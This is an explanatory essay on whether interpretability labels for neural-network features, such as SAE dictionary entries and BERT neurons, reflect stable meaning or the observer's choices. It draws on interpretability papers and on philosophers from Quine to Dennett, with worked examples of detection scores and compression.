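# Do the features of a neural network have a stable meaning, or one supplied by the observer?

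## What is a feature, and how does it get its label?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its task from examples. Its designers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training then sets the weights, which are millions or billions of internal numbers. The large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks that learn chiefly by predicting the next piece of text. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, people have to study a trained network to find out what it has learned. The field that tries to do this is called interpretability.

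Interpretability researchers look for units inside a network that respond to a recognisable kind of input, and they label each unit with a short description, such as "plural nouns" or "deception". They use these labels to explain a model's answers, to watch for dangerous behaviour and to change what the model does. These uses all depend on the label being true of the network. Some researchers think that a unit has a definite meaning, which a good analysis uncovers. Others think that the meaning comes from the observer, and depends on which examples somebody chose to look at, which person or model wrote the description, and which method picked out the unit.

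### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. The numbers at a given layer for a given input are called activations. A small model may have 512 of them per token at one layer, while large models have thousands. Any information the network has extracted from the text so far must be somewhere in these numbers, but they aren't labeled with what they represent.

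The simplest unit to name is a neuron, which is a single place in the list. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), a study of the image classifier GoogLeNet, many neurons seemed to match familiar ideas such as "floppy ear", "dog snout" or "fur". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve "neuron" for layers where the network applies some operation to each number separately, because the arithmetic distinguishes individual places only in those layers. In other layers, one could mix the numbers together and undo the mixing in the next set of weights, and the model would behave identically with completely different entries in the list.

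A direction assigns a weight to each activation in a layer, and the activation along that direction is the weighted sum. If a layer had only two activations, 3 and 1, the activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) would be 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. Directions first attracted attention in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "woman" gives a rough gender direction, and adding that difference to the list for "king" gives a list close to the one for "queen". Elhage and colleagues also mention a singular–plural direction.

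### From neurons to dictionaries

Labelling neurons one by one is difficult because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that no short label fits accurately, because it is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text.

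The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input in a layer than the layer has neurons by giving each property its own direction. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small network that had to pass five properties through a layer of only two numbers. When all the properties were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Such directions overlap, so the presence of one property looks like a faint trace of others, but this causes little error if the properties rarely occur together. In a layer of *n* numbers, only *n* directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be *nearly* at right angles grows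 exponentially with *n*.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. A neuron can also become polysemantic without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on–off neuron and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on for A alone, the network gets A right and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so the average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The second loss is lower, so training favors the neuron that responds to two contexts.

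Whatever the cause, researchers moved to directions, and they needed a way to find them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant offset, $d_i$ is the direction of dictionary entry $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the amount of that entry in $x$, which is never negative and is zero for nearly all entries on any one token. Each entry is an SAE feature. In the standard version, training makes the following quantity as small as it can, on average over a great many activations:

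$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared distance penalises a bad copy, the sum penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second penalty relative to the first. Designers usually hold every direction at length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the second penalty without using fewer entries, by shrinking the amounts and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some newer versions drop that penalty and instead keep the *k* largest amounts and set the rest to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained the standard version on eight billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. They built dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries, and studied one with 4,096 most closely.

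This objective rewards a good copy and few entries, and no part of it concerns meaning. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 SAE studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that recovering whatever structure the network really has is a separate goal. The researcher also picks the size of the dictionary and the value of $\lambda$. However, training does not use the first network's output, which Bricken and colleagues consider useful because the output can then serve as an independent check on the features. They said they were agnostic about whether a model is in some deep sense composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, but they read the recurrence of similar features in different models as a hint that features exist beyond any single model.

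"Feature" is the common name for all of these units, whether neurons, directions or dictionary entries, but it has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions and worked with one they admitted was slightly circular: a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term more broadly for any subspace of a layer's representation (a direction, or several taken together), and leave it to experiments to determine whether the subspace means anything. The broader definition is better for judging labels, because under Barez and colleagues' definition a unit whose label failed a causal test would not count as a feature of that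 concept at all, which would obscure the failure.

### From passages to a phrase

At first, people wrote the labels after looking at the images or passages on which a unit was most active. In OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Automated labelling is now the normal practice because dictionaries run to millions of entries. In this report, "the analyst" means the person or model that writes the label.

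Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a typical labelling procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran ten million tokens of text through a language model and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they took 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature was active and how strongly, and instructed a second language model, the explainer, to describe what the passages had in common. One feature was active in passages containing "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer labelled it, in substance, as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. A feature that tracks something over several paragraphs will probably get a poor label, as Paulo and colleagues acknowledge, because the explainer receives passages of only 32 tokens.

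To test the label, a language model acting as judge next receives it with a set of new passages, without the activations, and predicts whether the feature is active in each one. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages where the feature was active, ten from each tenth of its range from weak to strong, and 100 where it was not.

The detection score measures how well the judge tells active passages from inactive ones. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compute it as the probability that the judge ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the judge answers only yes or no, the score is the average of its success rates on active and inactive passages. If it accepts 90 of 100 active passages and rejects 80 of 100 inactive ones, the score is (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85. For other scores, the judge predicts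 how strongly the feature activates at every token, or spots wrongly marked tokens. The choice of score and settings can change how good a label looks.

In a detection test, the judge doesn't have to identify which word in the passage activated the feature, and a label can pass even if it leaves out a lot of detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them, but the label "floppy ear" would fit each of them reasonably well. For this reason, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns that reducing neurons to words loses information.

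Detection also involves only observation, so researchers have to change a feature to learn what it does. In ablation, they switch the feature off or set it to an average value and see what changes. In steering, they add the feature's direction to the activations and see how the output changes.

### Three claims in one label

The label "plural nouns" can describe a feature's input, its output, or what it represents. It can mean that plural nouns activate the feature, that the feature pushes the network towards writing plural nouns or treating a word as plural, or that the network itself uses the feature to track plurality. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw the same distinction for sentiment. A feature may predict whether a text is positive, help steer the model towards positive text, or carry the model's own decision about the text, and each of these needs its own test.

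In real models, the inputs that activate a feature and its effect on the output can suggest different labels. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, show a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes the concept of war when amplified. An input-side label for it would be something like "business competition", and an output-side label would be "war". Only the two together suggest trade wars and bidding wars. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 model that makes the model write words to do with reputation. Its effect is easy to state, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is 0.6, not far above guessing. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, steered a model strongly with a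 feature that is active on the word "primary". The model wrote "school" over and over, as though "primary" had been the previous word.

The representation claim is harder to pin down. Suppose, as an invented example, that an SAE feature is active on "dogs", "theories" and "children" and inactive on "dog", "runs" and "glass". The explainer labels it "plural nouns". The judge accepts 96 of 100 active passages and rejects 94 of 100 inactive ones. The detection score is 0.95, so the input claim holds about as well as such claims ever do.

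The output claim fails when the analyst tests it. The words "The keys to the cabinet" call for "are" rather than "is". When she ablates the feature on "keys", "are" remains the more likely continuation, exactly as before. When she steers with the feature on "The key to the cabinet", "is" remains more likely, and the network produces no extra plural nouns. Steering hard produces commas and the word "and".

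Suppose further that the later layers get grammatical number from some other direction and use this unit only as a hint that a list may be under way. Plural nouns appear in lists often enough for this hint to have been useful in training. The representation claim then fails too, because the network uses this unit for information about lists. Yet every passage the explainer saw did contain a plural noun, and the judge's score was fair.

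We can stipulate what the later layers do in an invented case, but in a real network, an ablation with no effect would leave doubt about whether the network uses the feature. Networks often have backup routes, so removing a feature that the network normally uses may make no difference. Philosophers also disagree about what a unit must do to count as representing plurals.

The standard procedure therefore tests the input claim but not the other two. Joshi and colleagues describe this gap in terms of causal inference. A detection score is evidence of association, because it measures how well the label predicts when the feature is active on text the explainer has not seen. Ablation and steering give evidence about interventions, but only for the prompts tested. People tend to read a label as a claim that the feature *corresponds to* the concept it names, and Joshi and colleagues argue that neither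 kind of evidence is enough to establish this. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis and grade the support for it. A few chosen passages are weak support, and success on unseen passages is moderate support. Stronger support comes from near misses, which are cases chosen because a rival label would get them right and this one would not. For "plural nouns", these might be lists made up entirely of singular nouns.

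### Four kinds of stability

One way to find out how much of a label comes from the network is to change one of four other things and see whether the label stays the same.

1. The examples. The feature stays the same and the passages differ: law reports in place of web pages, or weakly active passages in place of the strongest ones. The label is stable across examples if the analyst would still write "plural nouns".
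2. The analyst. The passages stay the same and another person or model writes the label. It is stable across analysts if they arrive at descriptions that pick out the same texts, whatever the wording.
3. The analysis. The network and its activations stay the same and researchers train the SAE again from a new seed, the random starting point of a training run. A feature is stable across repeated analyses if a plural-noun feature comes back.
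4. The feature itself. Researchers ablate it or steer with it, on inputs that played no part in writing the label. The label is stable under intervention if the output changes as the label would lead one to expect.

A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. Every analyst might label a feature "plural nouns" even though it disappears when the SAE is retrained, and a feature that returns in every run might have an effect on the output that no two analysts describe alike. The result of any one test needs interpretation. Analysts who disagree may be describing the same fact in different words, and a feature whose label changes with the source of the passages may still have a narrow speciality. Agreement can also mislead, because two language models that learned from much the same text may share a habit of description and both report plural nouns where there is only a list.

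If features have determinate meanings, these kinds of instability should behave like measurement error. Labels should converge as the examples, analysts and dictionaries improve, and interventions should confirm them. If the observer supplies the meaning, labels should keep changing with the observer's choices however good the methods become, because nothing in the network determines which label is correct. How stable are labels when the examples, analysts or dictionaries change, and where they are stable, is the network the reason?

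## What could make one label right and another wrong?

Philosophers had a version of this problem long before neural networks existed. It is hard to say what makes a word or a brain state about rabbits rather than about something else that is always present when rabbits are. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that machine-learning researchers inherit the problem once they go beyond the engineering use of "representation", which covers any internal encoding, and make claims about what a model represents.

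Part of the difficulty is that "feature" has two meanings. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for interpretability researchers, gives examples of papers that use the word both for a part of the network and for a property of the input, such as the colour red. Philosophers call the part the vehicle and what it stands for the content. A neuron, a direction or an SAE feature is a vehicle, and its label is a claim about its content, so two analysts can agree completely about the vehicle and still disagree about what it stands for.

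### Rabbit parts and badly lit horses

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known example in his 1960 book *Word and Object*. A linguist is studying a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so "undetached rabbit part" fits every use of the word too. Pointing doesn't help, because a finger that points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could point to two parts of the same rabbit and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But she would first have to translate "is the same as", and if she translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", the answers fit "rabbit part" again. Quine concluded that no fact about the speakers' behaviour makes one translation the right one.

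Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares Quine's linguist to a neural network for classifying images that learned to treat snow as the sign of a wolf, because every wolf in its training photographs was in snow. This confusion is easier to clear up than Quine's, because a photograph of a wolf on grass will show whether the network responds to the wolf or the snow, while no photograph can show an undetached rabbit part without a rabbit.

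Text can rule out some rivals to a label but not others. For example, an analyst might give the label "plural nouns" to a feature that is active on "dogs", "theories" and "children". One rival label is "words for several things", which she can test with "scissors", a plural noun that often names a single object. Another is "points in a text at which a plural noun has just ended", which no text can distinguish from the original label. She might hope to learn from the later layers whether the network represents words or points in a text, but she has to label those layers too, and she can always relabel them to fit either answer.

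This second rival label is probably harmless. Both labels lead to the same predictions about every input and every intervention, so choosing one over the other would never cause an error. Quine's argument also applies to every word in every language, so it gives no special reason to distrust labels on networks.

Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, from 1987, is a more serious objection to the view that a state means whatever causes it. In Landau and Keren's explanation, a certain brain state is caused by dogs, but a horse in poor light may cause it too. We want to say that the state still means "dog" and that the person has made a mistake. If a state means whatever causes it, though, this one means "dog or badly lit horse" and there was no mistake. A theory of meaning that rules out error is inadequate. The view also leaves open which cause the state stands for, since the dog, the light it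 reflects and the image on the retina all come before it in the causal chain.

The plural-noun feature has the same problem. Of 100 passages in which it was active, the judge rejected four. Suppose that in those four the feature was active on "lens", "bus" and similar words. It could be a plural-noun feature that sometimes activates in error, or a feature for plural nouns *and* for singular nouns that look like them. If the analyst widens the label to cover these words, the detection score will probably go up. She can keep widening it until it fits perfectly, but by then it is just a list of everything that activates the feature, and she learns nothing from it.

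### When any mapping will do

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if we have this kind of freedom to choose how physical states match the states of a program, almost any object runs almost any program. In Searle's example, the wall behind him would be running the word processor WordStar.

Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. Over four seconds, a rock passes through four physical states, r1 to r4, which all differ because its molecules never return to exactly the same arrangement. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B, so by these definitions it runs the program. The same method works for longer programs, with more physical states listed in the definitions.

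An observer can make a label fit a network that has learned nothing. If we feed 1,000 tokens of text to a network with random weights, and each token produces a different list of activations, we can collect the lists that occurred on plural nouns, join them with "or", and call the result "the plural state". The layer is then in the plural state exactly when the token is a plural noun, but all the grammar came from the person who sorted the lists.

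David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the mapping covers only what actually happened. A program also determines what *would* have happened from another starting state or with another input, and the mapping for the rock leaves this undefined. Chalmers found that requiring a mapping to cover these other cases was still too weak for very simple programs, those with no inputs and no internal parts, because any object containing a clock and a dial can meet the requirement. He therefore also required that the program's state divide into parts, that each part correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and that the causal relations among the physical parts match those in the program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) builds on this idea with a modern mathematical theory of causation.

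The made-up plural state fails Chalmers's test. It is undefined for token 1,001, and there is no reason to expect later layers to react to it as they would to a plural. If a plural label is right, swapping in the activations from a singular noun should produce the behaviour that goes with a singular noun, which is the idea behind interchange interventions. However, a recent theorem shows that a sufficiently complicated mapping can meet even a causal requirement for nearly any algorithm, so Chalmers's reply works only with some limit on the mappings.

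Even after ruling out silly mappings, we need an account of what gives a feature its content to decide which sensible label is correct. The main accounts differ on the plural-noun feature.

### What activates the feature and what it is for

On the simplest account, a state stands for whatever reliably causes it. The usual labelling procedure relies on something like this, since the explainer sees only the passages that activate the feature. This leaves open whether the label should be "plural nouns" or "plural nouns and words like 'lens'", which is the disjunction problem again.

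Fodor's own solution was to look at which causal connection depends on the other. Badly lit horses cause the "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs didn't cause it, the horses wouldn't either, but dogs would still cause it even if horses never did. By the same reasoning, the feature's activation on "lens" is a mistake if it happens only because "lens" resembles a plural. One could try to check this by retraining the network on text without plural nouns and seeing whether it still had a feature for "lens". But the new network might have no feature that clearly corresponds to the old one, and then the question would have no answer.

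Larger models also produce more chance correlations. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that the number of chance correlations between a model's activations and a given property rises with the model's size. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the similarity that other researchers had reported between different models' representations disappeared.

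A second family of theories starts from what a state is for. Ruth Millikan proposed in 1984 that a state's content depends on its function, the job that explains why systems of that kind have it. The standard example is the frog, which shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves. Such things cause the state that triggers the tongue, but frogs inherited this state because it got them food. On Millikan's view it therefore stands for food, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake. This is a plausible answer to Fodor, because a cause that plays no part in the state's usefulness doesn't count towards its content.

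On a use-based theory, the invented feature stands for lists, so "plural nouns" is the wrong label. The feature was useful in training only because later layers could use it as a sign that a list might be under way. Supporters of the causal and use-based theories could agree on every measurement anyone has made of this feature and still label it differently.

The usual objection to Millikan is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man. The copy behaves as the man would, but it has no history, so Millikan's theory implies that nothing in its head is about anything. Language models did not evolve either. Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory deals with this by letting functions come from learning and feedback as well as from evolution. Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but would acquire it as he learned what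 worked. A network's states presumably acquire content through training in the same way. Oddly, if a random number generator happened to produce a trained model's exact weights, the two models would give identical outputs, but only the trained one would start out with content. Whether a label was right would then depend on the network and its history, not on the observer, and nobody could determine it from the weights alone.

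A feature's training history can also be ambiguous. Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that language models go through more than one stage of training with different objectives, so it isn't obvious which stage sets a feature's function. A feature that arose because it helped to predict web pages might remain after later training because it helps to format answers. The way later layers use a feature can also fit more than one label. They respond to the invented feature by making commas and "and" more likely, which fits both "a list is under way" and "a comma is likely soon".

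### Patterns and compression

Daniel Dennett held in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns" that a pattern exists in data if a description that uses the pattern is shorter than a list of every item. The description can have exceptions, as long as it is still shorter with those exceptions included. A pattern can be real even if nobody has noticed it.

We can work this out for a label. Suppose that the feature is active on 500 of 10,000 tokens. To list which 500, we have to pick out one of the possible sets of that size, and this takes

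$$\log_2 \binom{10000}{500} \approx 2860 \text{ bits.}$$

Now suppose that the text contains 520 plural nouns, and that the feature is active on 480 of them and on 20 other tokens. With the label "plural nouns" in hand, we only need to list the 40 plurals on which the feature was inactive and the 20 strays:

$$\log_2 \binom{520}{40} + \log_2 \binom{9480}{20} \approx 200 + 203 \approx 400 \text{ bits.}$$

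Stating the label takes a few more bits, but it still saves over 2,400, so on Dennett's view the pattern is real. The same count can be used to test Fodor's disjunctions. Each stray takes about ten bits to list, so adding "or 'lens'" to the label is worthwhile only if "lens" accounts for enough strays to save more bits than the extra words take. A label that lists everything saves nothing. The made-up plural state also saves nothing, because defining it takes as many bits as listing the plural nouns.

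Compression doesn't always leave one best label, however, because a short label with many exceptions can take as many bits as a long label with few. Dennett accepted this even for people. He thought two observers could attribute quite different beliefs to the same person, with each attribution succeeding and failing at different predictions, and that there might be no deeper fact about which beliefs the person really had. So Dennett's patterns exist in the world, but there may be several in the same place.

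His criterion also depends on which data we try to compress. The sum above covers only the tokens that activate the feature, and it favours "plural nouns". The same sum for the feature's effects on the output would favour a label about lists.

### Charity towards a machine

Davidson also proposed another approach, which starts with the interpreter. Someone working out a stranger's words and beliefs at the same time has to assume that the stranger is mostly right about the world, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares Davidson's project with a version by David Lewis. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, whereas Lewis imagined having every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how to get from those facts to his beliefs, desires and meanings. Researchers who have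 a model's weights are in roughly Lewis's position, and they have found that making that kind of inference is still hard.

If we apply charity to the invented feature by choosing the label on which it is right most often, we get the wrong sort of answer, because the label "plural nouns and words like 'lens'" makes it right every time. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) discusses a similar problem with interpreting people, taken from Timothy Williamson. Alex thinks he can read character from faces. He looks at Bea and forms three false beliefs about her, which all happen to be true of Ceres, a woman in New Zealand whom he has never met. If the best interpretation is the one with the most true beliefs, Alex must be thinking about Ceres, which is absurd. Williamson's solution is to choose the interpretation on which Alex knows the most. Alex can see that Bea is in front of him,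 so he knows at least one thing if he is thinking about Bea, whereas his true beliefs about Ceres would be pure luck.

Cappelen and Dever change this once more for AI systems, proposing that we choose the theory of content that gives *us*, the interpreters, the most knowledge. The observer's interests affect only the choice of theory. After that, the system's training and surroundings determine what its outputs mean. Their main example is an invented program that rates loan applicants. Its output means "high risk" partly because its designers trained it on credit cases that human assessors had scored. With other training, the same program could have been about people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever apply this to outputs and leave internal states for later work, so it supports feature labels only by extension. When a rejected applicant in their story asks what one neuron's value of 13,483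 means, the bank answers that it doesn't mean anything by itself.

A correct label can also leave out what matters most. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". A system can also represent something as a belief, a goal or a supposition. An analyst who correctly labels a feature "deception" still doesn't know whether the model is planning to deceive somebody or reading a spy novel.

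### Turning the theories into tests

Harding tries to get something testable out of this literature without settling which theory is right. She gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, such as whether a subject is singular or plural:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
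3. Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

To test for information, she trains a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the property off the activations. If the probe succeeds on inputs it wasn't trained on, the information is there. To test for use, one changes the activations so that the information is lost. Write $h$ for the activations on some input, $a(h)$ for the activations after the change, and $g(h)$ for the probe's prediction. The change must make the probe less certain, so its entropy $H$ has to rise:

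$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))$$

A probe that is 99 percent sure of "singular" has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and one that is split evenly has an entropy of 1 bit. This should hold for every successful probe that could plausibly read the information the way the later layers do, because nobody knows how those layers actually read it. Probes for all other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before. Otherwise the change might have damaged something else, such as the network's information about which noun is the subject.

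The output then has to get worse *in the expected way*. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If the analyst has removed only the information about grammatical number, the two should end up at about 50 percent each. If the model instead gives "was" 99 percent and "were" 1 percent, it may be doing worse at the task, but it still has the information that the subject is singular.

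Cases of misrepresentation offer a way to test Fodor's problem experimentally. Harding's example is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations to indicate a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. One could test "lens" in the same way. If the model tends to write "the lens are", and changing the activations from plural to singular fixes the verb, the feature misrepresented "lens" as plural. If the change doesn't improve anything, there is no reason to call the feature's response a mistake.

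The invented feature meets the information criterion for plurals but fails the use criterion, because the model is still likely to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" after the feature is ablated. The label is therefore wrong for plurals and verb agreement.

Harding's verdicts apply to one task at a time. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation much less general, and so less useful as explanations. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, because representation and misrepresentation don't explain success or failure by themselves. Generality matters for labels, because someone who monitors a model for "deception" wants the label to hold on untested tasks. But that is a reason to test more tasks, and doesn't show that one task can support a general label. The misrepresentation criterion seems worth keeping, because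 without it we can't tell whether an activation is a mistake or part of what the feature means.

Harding acknowledges that real experiments fall short of this standard. Researchers can't train a probe for every other property, so they choose which ones to control for based on which explanations they take seriously. Their interests also affect how much the output must worsen before they say the network uses the information.

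### Is the explanation already in the network?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the strongest claim for determinate meaning. They hold that a network which generalises to new data must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that its internal computations are therefore already an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation leads to the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which is how closely the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the model's activations. For example, two programs that sort a list by different methods produce the same output, so only explanatory faithfulness would distinguish them.

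This definition gives the analyst something definite to be right or wrong about. It helps less with labels, because it compares numbers with numbers. If two explanations assign the same activations to every layer, but one calls a direction "plural nouns" and the other calls it "list under way", the definition counts them as equally faithful. So there could be a single correct description of a network's mechanism without a single correct set of labels for its parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt Harding's criteria for representation, and the choice of label has to rest on those.

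People who label features often make a bolder assumption, the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a network does consists of operations on features that each have a meaning people can understand. If so, a big enough catalogue of labels would describe the network completely. There are good reasons to doubt this. When we add 27 and 15 on paper, we carry a 1, which has a precise role in the calculation but is not a property of either number or of the answer. A network may well have many features like this, and an explainer given only input passages would either fail to label them or produce unfounded labels.

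Some of what a network has learned may also have no feature of its own. Dennett once heard the designer of one chess program criticise a rival program for thinking it should get its queen out early. This was a useful and accurate description of how the rival program played, but nothing inside it stood for "get the queen out early", and the tendency came from many other rules working together. None of this shows that labels are arbitrary where they do apply, because a network could have some features with definite meanings and do the rest of its work in ways that no label fits.

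### Two ways to depend on the observer

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that the observer contributes something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that the explanation is already in the network, but they also say that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person starts with and what she wants to do with it. Using an SAE commits her to the theory that features are sparse and lie along directions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a single event or explain it by the opening of ion channels. Both descriptions are correct, and which is better depends on what she is trying to find out.

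This is the weak form of observer dependence. The observer chooses the question, the vocabulary and the level of detail, and the network determines the answer, so labels can still be right or wrong. Similarly, a map-maker chooses whether to show roads or rainfall, but a map that shows a road where there isn't one is wrong. "Plural nouns" and "list under way" can both be right about the invented feature if we read one as answering "what activates it?" and the other as answering "what do the later layers use it for?"

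In the strong form, two labels with different meanings answer the same question, in the same vocabulary and at the same level of detail, and nothing in the network favours either of them. Disagreement between analysts is not by itself evidence for this, because they may have been answering different questions. Quine's rival translations, "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", are also poor evidence, because the choice between them would not affect anything a user of the label might do.

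To tell the two forms apart, we have to keep the question fixed and look for a case where the competing labels predict different results. Suppose the question is what the later layers use the feature for, and the two labels are "a list is under way" and "a comma is likely soon". A letter that begins "Dear parents" has a plural noun and probably a comma coming, but no list. If ablating the feature on "parents" makes the comma less likely, that is evidence against the list label. If ablation has no effect on the comma there but makes one less likely after "apples" in a shopping list, that is evidence against the comma label. Either result would support the weak form, because the network's behavior would favor one of two labels that had fitted equally well until then.

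New cases are especially useful for testing a label. Geiger and colleagues describe a child who sees two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces, and has to say whether both pairs match or both don't, or whether only one does. Suppose she succeeds, and we explain this by an internal state that stands for "these two are the same". We should then expect her to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she can tell up from down but fails the new task, the state stood at most for sameness of facial expression. A mapping that follows how the system works has a good chance of holding on new cases, whereas one fitted only to the old cases will usually fail. Geiger and colleagues accept that the predictions we care about still depend on our purposes.

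The strong form of the view that observers supply the meaning would gain support if analysts with the same question kept producing contradictory labels, those labels predicted new inputs and new interventions equally well, and more testing did not reduce the number of remaining labels. It would also gain support if labels for networks with random weights did as well on all of these tests, because there the analyst must be supplying the meaning. No single experiment can settle the matter, since the next input may break a tie or someone may think of a better label.

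## Does the label change when the examples change?

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that a neuron's label can change completely when the analyst switches to another collection of text. They used BERT, an older language model from Google, to turn each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the list as a neuron and read the sentences on which a given neuron was most active.

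Of 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" looked like a good label. In 58,645 passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences instead opened with a date and reported an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium in 2006 or an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from online novels, people were taking things out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

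To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team added a random sample of Wikipedia as a fourth collection and looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some the top ten for a random direction (one with random weights), and some were picked at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random pick.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
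|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

So the annotators were not just imagining patterns everywhere. But they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, and random directions did as well as neurons. There is no reason to expect training to have given those directions a role, so a clear pattern in the top ten examples is poor evidence that a unit stands for anything. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions a similar result from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found neurons in image models no easier to interpret than random combinations of them.

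Random directions matched BERT's "neurons", but this is less surprising than it would be in some other layers, because these neurons are positions in a summary vector and the network's arithmetic does little to distinguish one position from another.

### How ten clear examples can mislead

Somebody trying to work out what "east" means might look at the ten easternmost houses in each of four towns. The houses might all be bungalows in one town, farmhouses in another, and part of a new estate in a third. Each group of ten would have an obvious pattern because neighbouring houses tend to be alike, but the ten northernmost houses would have one too, so the pattern doesn't show what "east" means.

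Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the four collections sit in different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the neighbours of the sentence furthest along a direction tend to rank high too. In the Quora collection, the 1 percent of sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48 percent of all top-ten places. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the team left out the most distant tenth of the sentences, so outliers don't fully explain it.

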